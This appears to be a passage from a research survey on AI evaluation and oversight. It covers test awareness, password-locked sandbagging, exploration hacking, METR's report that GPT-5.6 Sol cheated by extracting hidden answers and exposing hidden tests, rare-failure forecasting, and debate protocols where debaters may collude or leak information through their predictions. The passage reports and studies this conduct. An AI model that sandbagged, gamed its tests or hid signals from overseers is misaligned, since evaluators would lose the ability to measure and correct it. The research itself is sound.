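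Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Blind guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve judges scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest release did best within each of the three commercial model families. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best AUROC on that benchmark was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

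These scores give a lower bound on δ. If no cut-off on the scores gives an advantage above *j*, the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − (1 − *j*)²/2. An AUROC of 0.76 therefore means that some cut-off has an advantage of at least 0.31, and 0.89 means at least 0.53. For these two collections of transcripts, δ is at least six times the 0.05 used in the worked example, and the bound on the failure rate in use is too high to be useful.

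The figures do not apply directly to other tests. Many of the evaluation transcripts were short question-and-answer exchanges that few users would write, and the real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. The judges saw both the inputs and the responses, and some of what they detected had little to do with testing. In a separate experiment with six models, 11% of the variation in the scores for real conversations depended on which model wrote the responses. A developer who builds tests from its own users' requests should get a lower δ, though nobody can prove how much lower.

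Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly. Most evidence on whether models consider the question unprompted comes instead from the chain of thought. Li and colleagues cite a system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) in which Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. Anthropic reports that its later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions it significantly more often than previous models. Such counts are lower bounds on how often models recognise a test, because a model can do so without writing it down.

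Awareness affects the failure rate only if it changes behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They study a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about oversight or scoring outside its assigned task. In a longer post on the work, OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought as training continues.

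One type of experiment comes closer to testing the weaker condition. Researchers find and suppress the internal representations that a model uses to reason about whether it is being tested, then measure whether it misbehaves more. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions from operators, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave somewhat worse in use than in tests, or that reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, it would reason the same way with real users and the tests would be accurate. Mowshowitz notes that the intervention had little effect on awareness that the model did not put into words, so the experiment could have underestimated the gap between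 behaviour in tests and in use. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes hints of test awareness and a tendency to reason about grading, again with modest effects on behaviour.

### When a model does worse than it could

Tests for dangerous abilities can understate what a model can do. A tester who concludes that a model cannot do something is assuming full elicitation, meaning that the test drew out the model's best possible performance.

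*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good responses on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt makes the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the ability itself. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. A tester can show that a model possesses an ability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that it doesn't.

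Further training, called fine-tuning, can reveal abilities that prompts miss. To test how reliably it does so, Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in models by training them to give strong answers when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations were poor, some of the performance stayed hidden no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, recovered most of the performance if the model's first attempts were good enough.

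Those experiments used models that were small even by 2024 standards. Greenblatt and colleagues also warned that fine-tuning might be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. This problem becomes more serious as models improve.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a tougher trial from 2025. One team trained five models with password locks, some to underperform deliberately on certain tests (sandbagging) and some as decoys, and a second team tried to identify the sandbaggers. Reading transcripts and asking the models to confess largely failed, because the first team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones closely. Classifiers that read the models' internal activations did better until the first team gave the models odd habits that set off false alarms.

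Fine-tuning on a single example from the test restored full performance in every case. It also improved the honest models, so it removed sandbagging without showing which models had been doing it. That may be enough for someone who only needs an upper limit on a model's ability. The institute argues that detection still matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also points out that outside testers often can't fine-tune the model, and that nobody can write a perfect demonstration for many open-ended tasks. The models in the trial underperformed because of a trained response to a password. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative would probably have to reason about when to do it, which might make it easier to catch.

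### Exploration hacking

A model might also resist the training that testers use to elicit its abilities. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model tries. If a model gives a working answer once in a million attempts, 100,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing even one, and without one the training has nothing to reinforce. A model that understood this could keep its performance low by avoiding its best answers, which researchers call exploration hacking. According to the AI Security Institute's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, exploration hacking could prevent any practical amount of training from fully eliciting what a model can do. Its example is a debater that could find the flaw in an argument but avoids finding it.

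*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) tested whether such resistance is possible. The researchers fine-tuned models to follow specific strategies for underperforming, then tried to elicit the hidden abilities with reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted and kept their performance on related tasks. The researchers also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training, and do so more often when they get that information indirectly from their environment. Neither finding shows a model successfully resisting without having been trained to, so the paper describes exploration hacking as a possible failure for sufficiently capable models.

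Full elicitation is therefore a stronger assumption than it looked in 2024. In the password experiments, reinforcement learning needed only a reasonable starting point. A tester who relies on reinforcement learning now also has to assume that the model does not steer its own exploration. As a partial check, the AI Security Institute suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model and treating the best as a minimum for what the model in training should discover. A model that falls well short would be suspect, but one that reaches the minimum could still be hiding something better.

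### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating.

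METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the score assumes |
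|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are representative |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given | An exploit shows the same ability as a solution |

Each of these assumptions is doubtful. A cheating attempt is weak evidence about whether honest work would have succeeded, because a model that can extract an answer has little reason to work it out. If honest work would have succeeded, the estimate of 11.3 hours is too low, and the test has failed to elicit the model's ability. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes equates finding a hidden answer with days of engineering. All three estimates also count undetected cheating as success.

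METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it might worry more about a later model with a much cleaner record, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A lower count of observed cheating could mean either that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better, and evaluators could not tell which from the count alone.

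### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Even if the test inputs match real ones perfectly, so that δ is zero, sampling cannot rule out very rare failures. After 3,000 clean tests, the rule of three still allows a failure rate as high as 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion queries. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it gets a harmful answer. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An ordinary test samples one answer to such a query and will usually record a pass, without showing how close the model came to failing. The elicitation probabilities of the riskiest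 queries in a small test also indicate how risky the worst query in a larger set will be.

The extrapolation method converts each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and assumes that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes for the extremes of random quantities. If they do, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

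For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the Gumbel assumption it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, even though the model never failed in the test.

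A deployment can be risky even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has one chance in 100,000 of producing one, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The method also forecasts this overall probability.

Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on queries that tried to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the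 scores.

The method avoids running billions of tests by making assumptions about the tail. The ten highest scores must already lie in the region where the line is straight, and using only ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. The method could not forecast the failures of a model that fails only when a particular trigger appears, because the model's elicitation probabilities on ordinary queries contain no information about the trigger. The forecast would be low however often the trigger appeared in use.

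The tester also needs more access. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one specific harmful output directly from the model. When they counted any output containing useful instructions, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. They did not test extrapolations to billions of queries because measuring the true answer was not feasible.

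Finally, the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so that δ is zero. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may find new uses for it. They suggest also running the forecasts on live traffic, using each day's queries to help predict the next day's. This makes a mismatch less likely, but the first of these forecasts comes only after the model is in use.

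## Human judgement as a black box and the need for a truthful debater

Tests estimate how often a model fails, whereas an interactive proof can give a guarantee about a particular answer. The best-known result about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, allows a weak verifier to check a prover with unlimited computing power. This would suit AI oversight, except that it fails when the answer depends on human judgement. Debate restores the guarantee by adding a second prover, but it requires assumptions about how both models behave.

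### How one prover can convince a weak verifier

IP is the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning one untrusted prover. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem states that the two classes are the same. The verifier can therefore check the result of a PSPACE computation even when the computation takes exponentially many steps, too many for the verifier to repeat.

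Any PSPACE problem can be written as a logical formula that applies "for every" or "there exists" to each variable. In a small example about a supply contract, let *x* be 1 if the supplier delivers late and 0 if it delivers on time, and let *y* be 1 if the client pays in full and 0 if the client pays less. The outcome is fair if exactly one of them is 1, meaning that the client pays in full for a punctual delivery and less for a late one. The prover claims that for every *x* there exists a *y* that makes the outcome fair. Anyone can check the four cases here, but a formula with 200 variables would have 2^200 cases.

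The verifier first turns the logic into arithmetic. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which simplifies to *x* + *y* − *xy*. The fairness rule becomes the polynomial *f*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *xy*), which equals 1 for fair outcomes and 0 for unfair ones. Unlike the original rule, the polynomial is also defined for numbers other than 0 and 1, such as *x* = 5. The verifier works modulo a prime, here 101. This gives a finite field, a set of 101 numbers that it can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The proof then takes three steps.

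1. The prover sends a polynomial *s*(*x*) that is supposed to equal 1 whenever some *y* gives a fair outcome. An honest prover sends 1 − *x* + *x*². The verifier checks that *s*(0) and *s*(1) are both 1.
2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 5, and computes *s*(5) = 21. To support this value, the prover sends a polynomial *t*(*y*) that is supposed to equal *f*(5, *y*), which is 5 − 29*y* + 20*y*². The verifier applies the rule for "or" to *t*(0) = 5 and *t*(1) = −4, and gets 21 as required.
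3. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7, and computes *t*(7) and *f*(5, 7) without help. Both are 782, or 75 modulo 101, so it accepts.

If the claim were false, the prover would have to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, so a false one matches the true one at a random point with probability at most 2/101. Otherwise the prover must defend a new false claim, and in the last step the verifier computes the true value itself. The full proof uses a much larger field and another trick to keep the degrees low.

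### Why the proof fails for human judgement

Now suppose that fairness depends on a lawyer's judgement instead of a formula. She can say whether it is fair for a client to pay in full for a late delivery, but the verifier's last step needs her answer for *x* = 5 and *y* = 7, which don't describe any delivery or payment. Some polynomial agrees with her on all the real cases, but computing its value at a random point generally requires her answers to all 2^*n* cases, where *n* is the number of variables. Although the prover could supply the value, the verifier could not check it.

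A result relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle, and IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false once computations can query a black box, so a better proof would not solve the problem. For example, suppose a prover claims that a random oracle returns 1 on all 2^*n* possible questions. A verifier who can ask only a few will almost certainly miss a single exception, like the lawyer sampling for one bad clause.

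Chen and colleagues quote a rule from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that an overseer can only treat human judgement as an oracle, and so has nothing to turn into polynomials.

This rule is only a heuristic. The team's statement of it does not define exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and a useful protocol that broke the rule would be welcome, since non-relativising techniques are often stronger. The rule also applies only when verification depends on something like human judgement. If a program can check the answer, as in the work of Amit and colleagues on models that prove their own answers, the algebraic methods can be used again. Relativising is also necessary but not sufficient, because an oracle for human judgement does not capture the limits of what the models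 know.

Treating judgement as a black box assumes very little about the judge, but it restricts what any protocol can achieve. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove a lower bound on the number of queries that any black-box protocol needs for a broad class of problems. Their protocol matches this bound, so they conclude that further progress on debate requires some assumption about the structure of human judgement.

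### Two competing provers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two models give answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner.

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE is much shorter than Shamir's. In the supply contract, a proposer claims that every delivery has a fair response, and a challenger disputes it. The challenger chooses a delivery *x*, the proposer chooses a response *y*, and the lawyer judges the resulting case. If the claim is true, the proposer has a fair response to either choice of *x*. If it is false, the challenger can choose an *x* for which no response is fair. With more variables, the models keep alternating and the argument is the same. The lawyer judges only one ordinary case, so the proof works whether fairness is a formula or her opinion, and it therefore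 holds relative to any oracle.

Irving and colleagues also apply the idea to counting. Suppose the proposer states how many primes there are below 2^100, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the challenger says which. After 100 such rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

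These results assume perfect play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an online post that compares several oversight proposals, makes this assumption explicit. A proposal "accesses" a class of problems if a person has a strategy under which an optimal model would answer all of them correctly, even if the person cannot verify the answers. A commenter on the post objected that physical machines probably cannot solve problems outside P, the class solvable in polynomial time. If so, no real debater can play perfectly on the hardest PSPACE problems, and arguments about perfect debaters do not establish that real ones are safe. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical training to achieve all of PSPACE.

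Similar results exist for two larger classes. NEXP contains problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length. RE contains every problem whose "yes" answers some program would confirm given enough time.

| Class | Needed without an oracle | Needed relative to any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, possibly malicious | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers that cannot communicate, possibly colluding | Two competing provers that can question independent copies of each other |
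| RE | Two provers that share entangled quantum bits, possibly colluding | Two competing provers with pointers into a memory of unlimited size |

The NEXP row uses cross-examination. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether some statement is true. The opponent does not know what it has already answered, so it can be sure of staying consistent only by answering from one fixed solution, which may be far too long for anyone to read. The RE row is of theoretical interest only, since no computer has unlimited memory.

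In every row, the proof that works with an oracle assumes that two provers compete. This is a much stronger assumption about the models than the proofs without an oracle make, since those hold even if a single prover is malicious or two provers collude.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The original theory gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption with a simple protocol.

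1. The proposer writes out every step of a computation, including a prediction of each human judgement it relies on.
2. The challenger names one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, asking a human at most one question. The proposer wins if the step is correct.

For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T*. The number of human judgements does not depend on *T*, so the lawyer would still read only one passage if her contract had 20,000 passages instead of 200. The protocol is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the verifier can finish their work in reasonable time. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

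The method only works for problems with a full written argument in which a person with enough time could judge every step. This excludes PSPACE problems whose solutions take exponentially many steps to write out, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the method as solving a more limited class of problems than the original proposal.

Even a polynomial-length argument can be too long to be practical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that reaches an answer through learned shortcuts whose steps no human can judge. If the human-readable version needs the square of the original number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. Breaking the problem into subquestions could shorten the argument, but a dishonest debater could then make an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can locate.

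Human judgements also vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second version in which the proposer predicts probabilities. In their example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning and predicts a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one study. If the challenger disputes this, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if the fraction who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

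This version requires the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of the human judgements all shift by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but does not depend on the length of the computation. Even so, with *K* = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, settling a single dispute takes about 20 million human judgements. Constants in such proofs are often loose, and the researchers' computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

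### What debate assumes of the models

These theorems assume that one debater follows the honest strategy. A developer cannot assume this of a trained model, so proponents of debate try to derive it from other assumptions. If the models compete, training brings them close to optimal play, and honesty is the winning strategy, then training should produce honest debaters. Honesty wins only if the honest debater is capable enough, relative to its opponent, to expose the opponent's lies.

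**Zero-sum incentives.** A zero-sum training reward does not determine what the models will pursue. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, warn that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a debater that tries to win can have another aim. They study the protocol with predicted probabilities, which tolerates errors of up to 1/600 when *K* = 1. A debater could shift its predictions up or down within that tolerance to convey information about a matter outside the debate. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent discrepancies across rounds limits this channel but does not eliminate it.

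Experiments also raise doubts about how much the adversarial format contributes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreements together. The cooperative format did 6.3% better on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. The comparison used one pair of models. Cooperation also does not protect the judge if both models settle on the same wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference on code and logic tasks, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

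**Near-optimal play.** Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would approach an equilibrium where both debaters try to tell the truth. How close training must get to equilibrium depends on the protocol. In doubly-efficient debate, honesty is a dominant strategy, so it wins whatever the opponent does. Some later protocols guarantee only that each dishonest strategy can be beaten, and the winning reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Li, Xun and colleagues argue that training for a dominant strategy is much more stable.

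The evidence from training so far is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises several results. In one experiment, self-play made judges more accurate. In another, reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In a third, debate training reduced reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the intended task) compared with standard training on AI feedback. Debate training can therefore help, but the debaters that learned to exploit their judge had not converged on honest play.

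Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with the same computational abilities. This fairly describes free-form debate, but in doubly-efficient debate the honest debater must instead be able to carry out the whole computation and predict human judgements accurately. If it can, a stronger opponent gains no advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate how accurately models can predict human judgements.

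Two copies of one model have the same general ability, but Engels and colleagues point out that a model may argue some positions better than others, regardless of which are true. The challenger's ability relative to the judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five model pairings met both conditions, and debate had no effect in the other two.

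### Is refuting a lie easier than telling one?

Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Chen and colleagues consider this claim the most worrying part of the case for debate, because it may be false in any given setting and the assumption of a truthful debater depends on it.

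The objection is weaker against doubly-efficient debate. If the proposer must write out every step and humans can judge each one, a theorem shows that the honest side can win against any opponent with a bounded amount of work. But the theorem does not guarantee that a challenger will report the errors it finds, and it does not cover arguments that leave steps out.

An early experiment by Irving and colleagues supported the claim in a favourable setting. Two programs debated which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier that received no other input. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the revealed evidence cannot be a lie, but debaters that write in ordinary language can misdescribe their evidence.

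The original debate proposal discouraged lying by having the judge vote against any debater caught doing so. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates between people, dropped the rule, partly because judges cannot always tell whether a debater has lied.

Short debates can also favour the wrong side. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses questions that ask whether every feature on a list is present. Suppose there are ten features, each present with probability 1/2, and all ten are in fact present. After seven rounds, the honest debater has revealed seven of them. A judge who considers only the features she has seen gives a 1/8 chance that all ten are present, so she decides against the honest debater. A dishonest debater can also use up rounds by raising unlikely problems that its opponent must answer.

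A judge can avoid the first difficulty by accepting the claim unless the challenger names a missing feature. Her verdict then depends on whether the challenger is able and willing to find one.

Carro and colleagues tested debate with much of this in place. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, one arguing for the true statement and the other for a false one. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, did not help.

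The debate helped people, but they still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time, even though the debaters were equally able and one always argued for the truth. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

### How far behind the debaters can a judge be?

In the theorems, the judge is always right about the step she examines, so it does not matter how much more capable the debaters are. But a real judge has to understand what the debaters write. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites earlier work suggesting that debate is useful only once the judge has some minimum level of ability.

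Engels and colleagues estimated the effect of a capability gap using four games in which one model acts as overseer and another tries to defeat oversight. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a gap of 400 points means the higher-rated player should win about ten times in eleven. They also gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game, then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability.

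| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret opponent among a group of players through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

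The percentages are calculated from the fitted lines. They assume oversight can proceed in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each percentage uses the number of stages that gives the best result, and every stage has to succeed.

At this gap, debate improves on random guessing by only 1.7 percentage points. It appears to do far better than the other three games because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins those games.

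The slopes of the fitted lines are more encouraging. On three of the four sets of questions, judges did better as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. On the fourth, ability made little difference to either side. However, Engels and colleagues prompted models to deceive and assumed that the two debaters would genuinely argue against each other. Their results therefore do not cover models that have learned to deceive in training, or debaters that collude.

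## Stable arguments and answerable subquestions in debate

Doubly-efficient debate makes the proposer write out every step of its argument, which takes too much work when the argument is long. Recursive debate takes less work. One model splits its claim into a few subclaims, and its opponent picks the one that looks wrong. The models then split that subclaim, and so on, until what remains is small enough for a person to judge. The prime-counting debate in the original proposal worked this way. This example relied on the challenger always knowing which half of the range held the mistake, but a real challenger may know that a mistake exists without knowing where it is.

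### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers now call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and the usual example comes from factoring.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number *N* is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly learn that the claim is false by running the Miller–Rabin test, which checks an equation that every prime satisfies. A failure proves that *N* is composite without revealing a factor. Neither debater can find the factors, because nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer, a difficulty that the RSA cryptosystem depends on.

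The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *N* into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *N*. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, and the honest opponent has to say which but can only guess. If it guesses correctly, the dishonest debater divides that interval into ten smaller ones, and the opponent must guess again. Reaching the factor takes about 300 correct guesses in a row, so the dishonest debater almost always wins.

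The problem also arises outside mathematics. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare it to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer is fairly sure that the function has bugs but can't point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either.

### The protocol

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the opponent, called the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of looking for the flaw. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

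The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If the final human judgement has weight 1 and the prover splits claims *d* times, the first reward has weight *w* = ρ^−*d*. The debate then goes as follows.

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier draws yes or no at random with that probability and pays the prover *w* if the draw matches its answer.
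2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or right. It then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The verifier draws a set of answers from these probabilities and works out whether they would make the current claim true. On average, this gives the probability that the new estimates imply for the current claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover earns the difference times the weight for the round. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses that amount. If it said "right", it neither gains nor loses.
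5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the weight grows by a factor of ρ. The debate returns to step 2.
6. After *d* splits, a person judges the claim that is left. The prover again names a direction and wins or loses the difference between the judgement, counted as 1 or 0, and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover wins. A person makes only one judgement per debate, as in the simple version of doubly-efficient debate, but nobody has to write out the whole argument.

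### Estimates that the prover cannot improve on

In the factoring example, the Miller–Rabin test shows that *N* is composite, so the estimator gives the claim "*N* is prime" a probability of 0. It gives each interval a 0.9 probability of containing no factor, with the constraint that exactly one interval contains a factor. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check.

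The prover could pick an interval and say that 0.9 is too low. It gains 0.1 if the interval has no factor, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 otherwise, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because the prover doesn't know where the factor is either.

The general version of this argument uses outcome indistinguishability, an idea from earlier work on fair prediction. The estimator's probabilities have this property if, on average over the inputs, each test in a given class accepts answers drawn from them and true answers at rates that differ by at most a small δ. Here the tests are small programs that can call the prover. If the prover could gain by naming the direction of the estimator's errors, its answers would provide such a test, so the property limits how much the prover can gain.

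To construct suitable probabilities, the proof starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever some test can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth by at least δ, the proof shifts them in the direction that the test indicates. A standard result about online gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, limits the number of corrections to about 2^*q*/δ². The finished estimator is therefore a fairly small circuit that calls the prover many times.

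Nobody can run this construction, because each correction compares the estimates with the true answers, which the overseer doesn't have. The construction proves that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find one.

The estimator must also have access to what the prover knows. Suppose the prover created *N* by multiplying two primes it had chosen. It would know which interval held the factor, so it could choose that interval, say that 0.9 was too high, and collect 0.9. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving writes that the theory needs a guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows. He suggests using similar models for the two roles and letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context. He expects the result to fail if the prover is a stronger or very different model.

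### 𝒜-provability and ρ-stability

So far the protocol stops a dishonest prover from profiting. To be useful, it must also reward an honest prover, which requires two assumptions about the argument.

The set 𝒜 contains the strategies available to the prover, such as all models of a certain size. An argument is 𝒜-provable if a single strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers the main question and every subquestion in the argument, and supplies the correct details that people judge at the bottom of the argument. The theorem requires these conditions to hold only with probability at least 1 − γ over the inputs. The prover must be able to answer even the subquestions that the debate never reaches, because the estimator's errors determine which ones the debate will reach.

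Stability limits how much errors in subclaims can affect the claim they support. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever the subclaims' answers are random and each is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer they imply for the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the errors are related, including when they all occur together or never at the same time.

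Suppose a prover argues that caffeine improves learning because most of 12 studies support this, and 8 of them do. The majority disappears only if at least two of those eight are misjudged, since misjudging two leaves six studies on each side. If each study is misjudged with probability at most ε, the average number of favourable studies misjudged is at most 8ε, so the probability of misjudging two or more is at most 8ε/2 = 4ε. This bound is reached when the eight studies form four pairs, each pair is misjudged together with probability ε, and no two pairs are ever misjudged at the same time. So ρ = 4, and it would still be 4 with 120 studies if two thirds were favourable.

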